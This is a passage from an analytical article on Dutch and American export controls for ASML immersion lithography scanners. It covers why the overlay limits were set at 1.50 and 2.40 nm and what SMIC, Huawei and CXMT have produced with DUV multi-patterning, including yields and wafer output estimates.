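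The totals in the two sources cover different things, since a chip with 80 masks has more than 34 patterning steps. The figure of 34 probably covers only the critical layers that EUV can take over. But the two sources report similar savings, with 25 steps in one and at least 20 to 25 masks in the other.

Each extra exposure takes scanner time. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour can complete only about 69 an hour for a layer that needs four exposures. The wafer also has to go through coating, developing, etching and measurement each time, so it spends longer in the fab, and the fab needs more machines for those steps.

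Extra steps also add more chances for defects. If each patterning step ruined 1 per cent of the chips, 91 per cent would still work after nine steps, but only 71 per cent after 34. Actual losses vary from step to step, but they accumulate in the same way.

### Can an overlay threshold make a node impossible?

Poor overlay makes good chips more expensive before it stops production, because a fab has to give up output or buy more machines to compensate. Graphien estimates that reprinting 30 per cent of exposures would require 30 per cent more scanners. ASML's immersion scanners are available more than 97 per cent of the time, which reduces the risk of keeping wafers on one machine.

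If these measures are not enough, yield falls. The 2007 roadmap found that yield had the largest effect on the cost of lithography, ahead of throughput and the number of wafers printed with each mask. When the share of working chips drops from 70 to 50 per cent, each good chip costs 40 per cent more if the cost of processing a wafer stays the same. A company selling phones in a competitive market might then abandon the process, although a government that wants a domestic supply of chips might pay the difference.

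There is strong evidence that a rule allowing a dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) of 1.6 nm but restricting 1.4 nm cannot make 7 nm production impossible. TSMC's first 7 nm process used immersion scanners without EUV, and ASML considered the 1980D accurate enough for that node. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has since made 7 nm chips with DUV multi-patterning.

The case is weaker at 5 nm. Metal lines at a 30 nm pitch have 15 nm spaces, so if the fab splits the lines between masks, the 12 per cent target allows an error of only 1.8 nm. ASML's 5 nm budget allows 1.5 nm for other sources of error. Combined with that, a DCO of 1.4 nm gives a total error of 2.0 nm and a DCO of 1.6 nm gives 2.2 nm, so both miss the target. A scanner with a DCO of 1.0 nm, like the 2050i, just meets it.

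The result depends heavily on the target. The 2020 roadmap allows the width of metal lines to vary by 15 per cent. If the same tolerance applied to the spaces, the limit would be about 2.25 nm, and both the 1.4 and the 1.6 nm scanner would meet it, though with almost no room for variation in line width. Under either target, the 1.50 nm threshold does not separate scanners that meet the limit from those that don't.

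A fab without EUV would therefore probably make its 5 nm lines with SAQP, where scanner overlay does not affect line spacing. Cuts have an overlay allowance of about 5.2 nm, well above the 2 to 2.5 nm that leading fabs achieve on their products. Vias remain the hardest part because they may need more than four exposures, each of which has to align with both the metal below and the other exposures.

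Tom's Hardware states that DUV multi-patterning can reach 5 nm at enormous cost, while Graphien in 2023 considered the question open. Leading manufacturers adopted EUV for this node, so their results are not direct evidence of what DUV can do. The geometry does not rule out making 5 nm chips with immersion scanners, but it doesn't show what fraction of the chips would work. If only a small fraction did, a fab could make some working 5 nm chips but not enough to supply a large market. Better overlay would raise that fraction, as would better etching, deposition and measurement, which the scanner thresholds do not limit.

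## Why were the lines put at 45, 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres?

Officials have explained why they want to control advanced scanners, but not why they set the limits at 45, 1.50 and 2.40 nm, and no government has published a calculation behind any of these numbers. Most likely, they decided which machines to control and then chose figures that separated those machines from the rest. The 45 nm figure came from older export lists, 1.50 nm is halfway between the specified overlays of two neighbouring ASML models, and 2.40 nm is just below the specified overlay of an older model.

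### The Dutch reasons

The Dutch foreign trade minister, Schreinemacher, announced the controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She wrote that the government had chosen them as precisely as possible, using the word "chirurgisch" (surgical), to avoid needless disruption of supply chains and to take account of the international level playing field. She said the controls would cover the "most advanced" DUV immersion lithography, but did not define the term.

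The ministry gave its security reasons in the explanatory note printed with the regulation in the Staatscourant in June 2023. It said the listed equipment is used to make chips with an advanced architecture, which can contribute crucially to advanced military applications. It named high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, and wanted to check the end user and end use before each export. It called the requirement proportionate and expected it to affect very few companies and a small part of their product portfolios. Its estimate of 24 initial applications also included protective covers for EUV masks and equipment for depositing films, so it doesn't show how many scanners officials had in mind.

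The ministry used weaker wording for the 2024 extension, writing in the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) that scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nm "can" also be relevant to advanced chips. It expected nine applications at first and again described the affected equipment as a small part of company portfolios.

Even a small part of ASML's portfolio can account for a large share of its sales. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2024, most of them from the 1980 series. One licence application can also cover several machines, so nine applications could cover more than nine scanners.

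Neither explanatory note says which chip generations count as advanced or links them to an overlay value. A derivation may exist in unpublished papers, because much of the discussion was confidential:

- Schreinemacher attached a confidential annex to an earlier letter on chip exports, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), and declined to describe the positions of other governments.
- Members of parliament asked whether an American official had requested a ban on older DUV machines in June 2022. In her answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), she cited the confidentiality of the conversation.
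- In January 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict lithography machines above certain performance thresholds. According to the American Enterprise Institute, they have never published the details.

### The American reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in October 2023 that it had used a "scalpel approach", imposing the narrowest restrictions that would hold back China's military modernisation without unduly interfering with trade. It was responding to companies that had found its October 2022 rule too broad, so the phrase describes that rule, not the overlay limits.

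The bureau had determined that the equipment added by the new rule was, "with limited exceptions", used only for logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or below, or chips with non-planar transistors. The 1980Di must be one of those exceptions, since ASML also sells it to factories that make older chips. To allow for this, the bureau applied its zero de minimis level only to machines bound for advanced production.

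The bureau explained its reasoning on overlay in two sentences. It wrote that the change recognised progress in immersion scanners and the shrinking features of advanced chips, and that such scanners were needed to "improve resolution by reducing the total edge placement error". The wording is loose, since overlay affects how well a fab can combine exposures, not the resolution of a single one. The bureau did not say how much error a chip can tolerate, how many exposures it had assumed or how low the share of working chips would have to be to count as failure, so nobody can calculate 1.50 or 2.40 nm from its explanation.

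The bureau dropped a control on machines that deposit thin cobalt layers after a company pointed out that factories also used them for 65 nm chips. For scanners that can make both old and new chips, it relied instead on licensing and end-use conditions.

Neither overlay limit fits the stated target of 16/14 nm, because a limit derived from the 14 nm node would have been well above 2.40 nm. A 14 nm chip needs an on-product overlay of about 5 nm, so even the uncontrolled 1965Ci, with an MMO of 4.5 nm, leaves some room for other errors. Graphien therefore expected the 2023 limits to block 10 and 7 nm logic but not 14 nm.

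### 45 nm is an inherited number

The 45 nm limit is older than the control on immersion scanners. Officials introduced that control by lowering the K factor from 0.35 to 0.25. They kept the limit at 45 nm, although the American bureau cited the shrinking features of advanced chips as a reason for the revision.

With K at 0.25, any limit from about 36 to 48 nm would cover scanners with a numerical aperture of 1.35 and exclude every dry one. There is no optical reason to choose 45 over 40, so the simplest explanation is that 45 was kept for continuity.

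### Does 1.50 nm mark a chip generation?

The technical explanation is that 1.50 nm separates scanners built for leading-edge production from older ones. ASML's product page describes the NXT:2000i as designed for high-volume manufacturing of advanced logic and DRAM. The scanner also met ASML's overlay budget for 5 nm chips, which was tighter than the budget the 1980D met for 7 nm.

The threshold therefore fits 5 nm production better than 7 nm. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC, Intel and SMIC all used the 1980i for their 7 nm technologies. To keep such machines out of 7 nm production, a government would have needed a limit of at least 1.6 nm.

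The chip generation that an overlay figure corresponds to also depends on how the chip is printed. SemiAnalysis gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for the main EUV scanner ASML shipped in 2021, worse than that of ASML's best DUV machine. The EUV scanner could still be used for the most advanced chips because it prints finer lines in a single exposure, so fewer patterns have to be aligned. SemiAnalysis declined to say what the overlay threshold for 14, 7 or 5 nm chips should be.

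### Or a gap in ASML's catalogue?

The commercial and diplomatic explanation for the 1.50 nm line is based on the models on either side of it. ASML specifies 1.4 nm for the 2000i and 1.6 nm for the 1980Di, and 1.50 nm is exactly halfway between them. The two machines produce almost the same patterns, so there is little physical reason to divide them there.

The order of events supports this explanation. In July 2022 the Taipei Times (2022) reported that the United States was pressing the Netherlands for a much wider ban on ASML's sales to China. That December, Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that several factors shaped export controls on chip technology. Alongside security risks, she listed the strategic position of Dutch companies, the value of that position to the EU, and geopolitics.

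When she announced controls on the "most advanced" immersion scanners three months later, ASML had not received an exact definition. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, the company took the phrase to mean "critical immersion", a category it had already presented to investors, which covered the 2000i and all later immersion models. The government published its overlay limit nearly four months later, on 30 June, and ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) named the same machines.

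A line here would have suited both governments as a compromise. Washington gained a control on the newest immersion scanners, and ASML could keep selling the 1980Di to China. In March 2023 ASML said it expected no material effect on its finances and that less advanced immersion machines served makers of older chips well. But ASML had an interest in reassuring investors, and its forecast also relied on demand elsewhere.

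Later sales are weaker evidence for the compromise. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 1980 series dominated Chinese purchases of immersion scanners in 2024, but by then every newer model needed a Dutch licence, so buyers may have chosen the 1980 series because of the rule. No official has said publicly that the government left the 1980Di out of the rule because of its sales.

The technical and commercial explanations overlap, because ASML's "critical" category is partly a judgement about what the machines can do. Officials could have adopted the category for technical reasons and also welcomed its small commercial cost. Still, ASML's catalogue explains exactly where the line falls better than any overlay requirement does.

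Any limit from 1.4 nm to just below 1.6 nm would divide ASML's models in the same way, but Nikon specifies 1.5 nm for its S635E, so 1.50 nm is the lowest inclusive limit that covers both that scanner and the 2000i. Japan took part in the January 2023 talks, so the negotiators may have considered the S635E, though no published statement confirms it.

### Where 7 nm fails, or where the 1980Di ends?

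Graphien offers a technical reason for 2.40 nm. At the 7 nm node, fabs without EUV needed three or four exposures for a handful of critical layers, more than anyone had attempted before with immersion scanners. Fabs normally spread those exposures across a group of matched machines, an approach that Graphien says failed at an overlay of about 2.5 nm. Keeping each wafer on one machine would not improve on that overlay if a fab could only buy machines with a single-machine error of about 2.5 nm.

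The argument explains why a limit on DCO might use a number associated with MMO, but it does not establish that 7 nm production fails at 2.5 nm, because Graphien gives no measurements or yields. ASML's budget for 7 nm allowed the scanner 2.5 nm, and the company considered the 1980D good enough at that level. On those figures, 7 nm production still works at 2.5 nm, so a limit meant to block it should have included the 1965Ci, whose DCO of 2.5 nm puts it just outside the 2.40 nm limit.

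A simpler explanation is that American officials wanted to cover the 1970Ci and 1980Di. News reports described the planned restrictions before the rule with the 2.4 nm figure appeared in October 2023. In June, SiliconANGLE (2023), citing Reuters, reported that a coming American rule would stop older machines such as the 1980Di from reaching six Chinese facilities. TechCentral's *US, the Netherlands set to hit China's chip makers with one-two punch* (2023), an agency report, also described a plan to withhold more Dutch equipment from specific factories. In July, BNN Bloomberg (2023) referred to "even older" DUV machines and about half a dozen plants.

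This reading doesn't explain why the limit wasn't 1.6 nm, which would have been enough to cover the 1980Di. A limit that tight might have missed the 1970Ci, whose exact DCO is unpublished. ASML could also have avoided the limit by specifying a slightly less accurate 1980Di, at 1.7 nm for example. Extending the range almost to the 1965Ci made both problems less likely, though the American bureau has not said this was its reason.

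Graphien's account may well be right that officials targeted the 1980Di because chipmakers had used it to make 7 nm chips. But the evidence that 2.40 nm is a physical limit is much weaker than the evidence that it is a boundary between scanner models.

### Why there are two overlay limits

The United States could have controlled the 1980Di along with newer machines by setting a single limit of 2.40 nm. A separate range from 1.50 to 2.40 nm let it treat the 1980Di differently. Patel and colleagues report that ASML expected the October 2023 rule to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its annual shipments to China, and described the effect on the 1980Di as limited to "a handful of fabs". China had more than 100 fabs built or under construction. According to the same analysis, even SMIC could still receive the 1980Di at every site except the two where it made 7 nm chips.

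Patel and colleagues considered this much too lenient, because a company could move machines between sites or later convert a factory to advanced production. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, made a similar criticism two years later, describing the most advanced immersion machines as barred from all of China and the less advanced ones as barred only from specific buyers. However, Dutch law has required a licence for both groups since September 2024, regardless of the buyer. Whether new ASML machines in the two groups are treated differently now depends on the government's licensing decisions.

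The Dutch government adopted the American figure without explaining why it was set at that value. In a statement quoted in Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*, Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, said that she was acting "for our safety" and that technological developments had increased the risks of exporting these machines. The 1980Di had been on sale since 2015, so the developments she meant were probably in what chipmakers had learned to do with it.

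Other accounts emphasised relations with Washington. teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* called the decision a practical move that should ease tension between the governments, and ASML (2024) expected it to harmonise licensing. Security concerns may explain why the Netherlands extended its controls, but the 2.40 nm figure follows from the American exception, which returned licensing to a country only if that country listed the same machines.

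### Is dedicated chuck overlay the wrong measure?

The use of DCO, whatever its numerical limit, has a practical explanation. Dutch export policy is country-neutral, as Schreinemacher explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink* (2023). In October 2024 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the measures apply to products, not companies. A Dutch rule that follows these principles cannot simply name Chinese factories, so it must be based on a property of the machine, such as DCO.

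The American Enterprise Institute defends this kind of control because aperture, overlay and wavelength are measurable, and under a rule based on them officials do not have to prove that an exporter knew how a buyer would use the machine. The institute proposes replacing rules based on chip generation or declared use with such limits, although the Dutch scanner items already contain all three parameters.

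DCO is the easiest of the published overlay measures to check on paper, because it doesn't depend on a second scanner, a reference wafer or the customer's factory. This doesn't explain why the limit is 1.50 nm, since officials could check a limit of 1.3 or 2.0 nm just as easily.

Graphien objects that the measure has little to do with how a fab runs. Graphien writes that fabs never work in single-machine mode in high-volume production. They work to MMO and then check the result on the product, so a DCO of 1.6 nm overstates the accuracy a customer gets in normal operation.

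The same article counters that a fab needs to keep wafers on one machine only for a few difficult layers. Scanners are available more than 97 per cent of the time, so each is out of action for at most about 11 days a year. ASML's service contracts bring engineers within hours of a serious failure. A chipmaker that can't buy a better scanner may accept the delays, so the single-machine figure is a reasonable guide to what it could achieve.

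The choice between DCO and MMO also makes little difference to which machines need a licence. ASML and Nikon have published enough figures to compare five scanners on both measures:

| Scanner | DCO | MMO |
|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm |
| Nikon S635E | 1.5 nm | 2.1 nm |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm |
| Nikon S622D | 2.0 nm | 3.5 nm |
| ASML NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm | 4.5 nm |

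The order is the same in both columns, even though the two companies measure MMO differently. MMO limits of 2.3 and 4 nm would have sorted these five scanners the same way as the DCO limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nm. MMO limits would have been more familiar to production engineers, but the regulation would also have had to specify the reference machine or wafer.

Neither measure accounts for speed. In a later article, Lithos Graphien points out that the American government had restricted overlay but not throughput, which strongly affects a scanner's value even though it does not make a new chip generation possible. A faster scanner makes up for the output a fab loses when it works around poorer overlay. The Dutch control on speed upgrades covers only scanners already within the listed limits.

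## What have Chinese chipmakers produced with immersion scanners?

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made three generations of 7 nm-class logic chips without EUV. The newest is slightly denser than a TSMC process that uses EUV, though it falls short of 5 nm. Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ more than twofold, and reported yields for AI chips are around 20 per cent. Analysts say SMIC used ASML's 1980 series scanners for its 7 nm work, but newer models also reached China before the licence rules took effect, so the chips alone don't show how much the 1.50 nm threshold has limited SMIC.

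### A Bitcoin chip and a phone processor

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and measures them, found SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip in a Bitcoin mining machine. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, it called the chip the most advanced SMIC product it had seen. MinerVa, the customer, said production began in July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one small block of logic and needs little memory. TechInsights thought the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with smaller logic and memory cells.

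Not everyone agreed that SMIC's N+1 process should be called 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that its gate and metal pitches equalled those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that its fin pitch was larger. But its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic, were six wiring tracks high, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's process. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, reported that TechInsights classed the process as 7 nm because of the size of those cells. SMIC had gained density from layout as well as from finer lines, so its scanners did not have to print lines as fine as the name "7 nm" implies.

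The Kirin 9000S, a more demanding product, appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone at the end of August 2023. TechInsights opened the phone, identified SMIC as the chip's maker from features on the die (the piece of silicon itself), and measured the die's area at 107 mm². The chip's circuit dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and larger than those of 5 nm chips. After measuring the gate, fin and lower metal pitches, the firm identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process. The die was only 2 per cent larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5 nm, but it had fewer AI cores.

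### How close is N+3 to 5 nm?

The next process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that was still significantly less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm processes. The measurements are available only to subscribers.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines a chip made on SMIC's N+3 process. The SemiAnalysis laboratory cut thin perpendicular slices through the chip, one across the fins and one across the gates, and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. It did the same with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on N6, a TSMC process that uses EUV. M0 to M3 are the lowest metal layers, counted upwards from the transistors.

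| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

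Most values in the N+2 column were calculated backwards from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. The density calculation for that column assumes that only the height and gate pitch of the cells changed. The density figures in the last two columns are a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a storage element, so they describe the process rather than the finished phone chip.

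These measurements show that the gate pitch has shrunk by about a tenth since N+2, although Tom's Hardware took TechInsights' wording to mean that the fin and gate pitches had hardly changed.

SMIC needs more process steps to achieve its lead over TSMC's N6. TSMC's finest metal lines need only double patterning, while the N+3 lines at a 32.5 nm pitch alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, a sign of self-aligned quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that the fins were also made with quadruple patterning, because the fin spacings in the processor cores and in a block of memory both fitted a single grid of 32 nm, a quarter of 128 nm.

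The most impressive layers are therefore optically easy for the scanner. It prints the starting lines for the fins and for M0 at a pitch of about 130 nm, far above its limit of 76 nm, which is twice the resolution ASML quotes for an immersion scanner. M1 is harder because its 38 nm pitch is produced by doubling from starting lines at exactly that limit. In all these self-aligned layers, overlay matters mainly for the cuts and vias.

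Calling N+3 a 5 nm process is generous. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its successor, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, which they equate with TSMC's 5 nm. N+3 has 82 per cent of that density. It is further behind in efficiency. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Both Huawei's core design and the process contribute to that gap.

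### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei's latest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gains density by bonding two dies of about 121 mm² face to face, a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding. The chip powers the top Mate 90 phones, launched in October 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), the analysis group Kurnal Insights published photographs of both dies. One holds the computing logic and the other memory. An online commentator identified the logic die as N+3 and the memory die as N+2, but a photograph from above is weaker evidence of a process than a cross-section.

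Huawei says the chip has an equivalent density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million. This figure counts both layers over one footprint, so it can't be compared with those in the table. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, notes that the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, which raises the question of how much logic Huawei has stacked. Before the launch, the head of Huawei's consumer business said the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). If the commentator is right about the processes, the chip uses no finer lithography than the Kirin 9030.

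### AI processors

Huawei's early AI processors are poor evidence of what Chinese chipmakers can do with immersion scanners, because TSMC made many of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend processors from TSMC in violation of export controls, and relied on that stock through 2024 and 2025.

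The current generation depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI, a research group, says the Ascend 950 is made on SMIC's N+3 process. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors of all types in 2026, including about 1.07 million 950s. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of about 665 mm² in the previous model, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from a less mature process.

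Nvidia's new Rubin processors are made on a TSMC process with twice the density of N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, counting both volume and performance. It attributes the limit on Huawei's volume mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM beside the processor, rather than to logic wafers.

### Memory chips

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has passed the 18 nm mark where American officials wanted to stop it. Their rules of October 2022 targeted DRAM at 18 nm or below, and Graphien thought in 2023 that the new overlay limits might well keep CXMT at 18 nm. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of the Mate 80 phones, with a packaging date of November 2025. Die dimensions from X-ray scans fit a density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, roughly equal to what other makers call 1z, the third of the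 industry's 10 nm-class generations. The 18 nm mark corresponds roughly to the first. Samsung memory in the same phone series was from the fourth generation, which Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022.

*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM platform, along with two 24-gigabit chips. The announcement includes no pitches to compare with those of a foreign generation. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's volume at a little over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, several times any estimate for China's advanced logic.

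NAND flash is weaker evidence of a scanner's overlay, because any immersion scanner can print it. The October 2022 rules set their NAND threshold at 128 layers, and a year later Graphien described expansions past 200 layers at YMTC, China's main NAND producer.

### Yield, price and monthly output

Two reports put SMIC's yield for AI chips at about 20 per cent. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes the first, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the second, Tom's Hardware reports that four in five of the chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, miss their targets. It compares this with yields above 60 per cent in test runs of TSMC's 2 nm process, which uses EUV.

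Yields are only fairly compared between chips of the same size, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. A yield of 20 per cent on a 665 mm² die means about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, 38 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work, and 71 per cent of dies the size of the Kirin 9030, at about 140 mm². The same process can therefore have a low yield for AI chips and a much higher one for phone chips, which Patel and colleagues say is why SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to phone chips.

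SMIC charges 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 7 and 5 nm production, according to a Financial Times report cited by Evertiq. If that is the price per wafer, low yield raises the cost of each working chip further. For example, if a wafer costs 45 per cent more and holds half as many working chips, each chip costs 2.9 times as much.

Estimates of output conflict:

| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month | Basis |
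|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SemiAnalysis's own estimate, which it calls conservative |
| CSIS | SMIC's target for 7 nm | 50,000 by end of 2025 | Industry sources |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | China's output at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm levels | Under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years | Unnamed sources |

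The Nikkei numbers come from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which does not state the period they cover, though such figures are usually monthly. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity, the number of wafers a line could process, with output, the number it does process, but this hardly explains all of it. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes.

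Even the low figure would be enough for Huawei's AI processors. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 20 per cent, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects would take about 6,000 wafers a month. This fits Epoch AI's view that memory limits Huawei more than wafers do. For other companies, the limit may well be wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill.

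### Which scanners did SMIC use?

A teardown cannot show whether a chip was made on a scanner with a dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) of 1.4 nm or one with 1.6 nm. Ahmad and Wagner decline to say from their cross-sections even which layers of the TSMC chip used EUV, because the images show double or quadruple patterning but not the wavelength of the light.

Some of the equipment was certainly foreign. Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that SMIC made Huawei's 2023 chip with machines from ASML and the American suppliers Lam and Applied Materials, though the report named no scanner model. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* refers only to a lack of access to the most advanced equipment, despite its headline.

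Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that SMIC had used ASML's 1980 series scanners to make 7 nm chips. They described the scanners as "perfectly capable" of that node, and probably of more advanced ones if a fab can ignore speed and yield.

Chinese chipmakers could also buy newer machines. The 2000i was on sale for five years before it needed a Dutch licence. The partly revoked licence for the 2050i and 2100i shows that Chinese fabs had at least ordered those models, though ASML did not name the customers.

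How much the 1.50 nm threshold restricts SMIC depends on which scanners it used. If SMIC made N+2 and N+3 on the 1980 series, the threshold left a scanner good enough for both on the market, and SMIC could buy more without an overlay-based licence until November 2023. If it relied on the 2000i or later models, any more of them would need an export licence, and SMIC would otherwise have to add capacity with less accurate machines.

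The Kirin 9000S is not evidence for one over the other. Its wafers spent months in the fab before the phone that uses it went on sale, so SMIC exposed them before the Dutch rule took effect, when the company could still buy any immersion model without a Dutch licence.

The N+3 pitches are better evidence, though indirect. By the 2013 roadmap's method, the cuts in self-aligned lines at a 32.5 nm pitch tolerate an overlay error of more than 5 nm, and both scanners stay well within that limit. None of the published dimensions requires a 2000i. Sales also support this, since most of the roughly 90 immersion scanners that Chinese buyers received in 2024 were from the 1980 series. Many of these, however, went to fabs that make older chips.

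Hua Hong may provide a cleaner test of whether the 1.50 nm threshold matters. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders. If Hua Hong equips its lines with scanners bought after September 2023 and reaches yields similar to SMIC's, the threshold cannot have mattered much for these processes.

### How many immersion scanners does China have?

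*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) puts the number of scanners in China at about 350, without separating Chinese from foreign owners. It values them at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million each, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made. The writer seems to be the same industry veteran as Graphien.

A much larger number in circulation, 1,400, comes from ASML's China president, Shen Bo, in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). He was counting everything ASML would have installed in China by the end of 2023, including dry scanners and the separate instruments that measure wafers.

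The two figures are compatible. Subtracting the roughly 90 machines delivered in 2024 from 350 leaves at most 260 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, and subtracting later deliveries leaves fewer, so immersion scanners made up less than a fifth of the 1,400.

A third figure, 600, comes from a mistranslation. Shen said ASML aimed to be able to build 500 to 600 DUV machines a year for the global market. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* first presented this as the number installed in China, then corrected the translation in the text. Its guess that China had fewer than 600 scanners in 2023 seems to rest on the same error.

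Advanced logic needs only a small part of the fleet. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour could in theory expose about 200,000 a month. At half that rate, a fab making 60,000 wafers a month with 34 critical patterning steps each would need about 20 scanners, or about 50 if it printed all 85 or so layers of a 7 nm chip on immersion machines. Most of the 350 scanners in the fleet belong to other companies or make other products, but the fleet is large enough to leave room for running some of them slowly.

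### Trading output for overlay

A fab has three general ways to get better overlay from a scanner it already owns, and each uses up machine time.

A chipmaker can keep a wafer on one scanner, which on the 1980Di means an overlay of 1.6 nm instead of 2.5 nm. The wafer then has to wait whenever that scanner is busy or down, even if others are free.

A chipmaker can measure more alignment marks on each wafer. Each reading contains some random error, which averaging reduces in proportion to the square root of the number of readings, so measuring four times as many marks halves the error. Extra marks also show where a wafer has stretched unevenly. At 275 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 13 seconds. If measurement is the slowest step, adding three seconds to it would cut the rate to about 224 wafers an hour.

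Rework is possible only after exposure and before etching, while the pattern is still just in the resist. The fab checks the pattern and, if the error is too large, strips the resist and prints again with corrections calculated for that wafer. Graphien considers this the most accurate method, since the fab knows exactly where the pattern landed. If 30 per cent of exposures fail, including repeats, the fab needs 143 exposures to get 100 good wafers.

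@lithos_graphein writes that Chinese fabs kept making advanced chips partly by using basic operating methods that most Western fabs will not accept. In the example above, halving the speed of all 34 critical steps would require about 20 more scanners, worth some $1.4 billion. That is a large expense for a commercial fab but less so for a national programme, given that Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chip-making equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024 alone.

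### A failed threshold or an intended cost?

Graphien argued in 2023 that a rule allowing the 1980Di does not block 7 nm "in the least", because a fab can make up the difference by spending more. The record since then supports this argument if the rule was meant to prevent production. Even 20,000 wafers a month is well beyond a demonstration, and SMIC has since added a denser process.

The opposing view is that the controls are meant to raise China's costs. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that the controls have made advanced chips more expensive and complex for China to produce, but haven't stopped production. Higher prices, low yields and Huawei's small share of the world's AI computing power are all consistent with this. @lithos_graphein is even more confident and expects the chips that China can make today to become obsolete while Washington waits.

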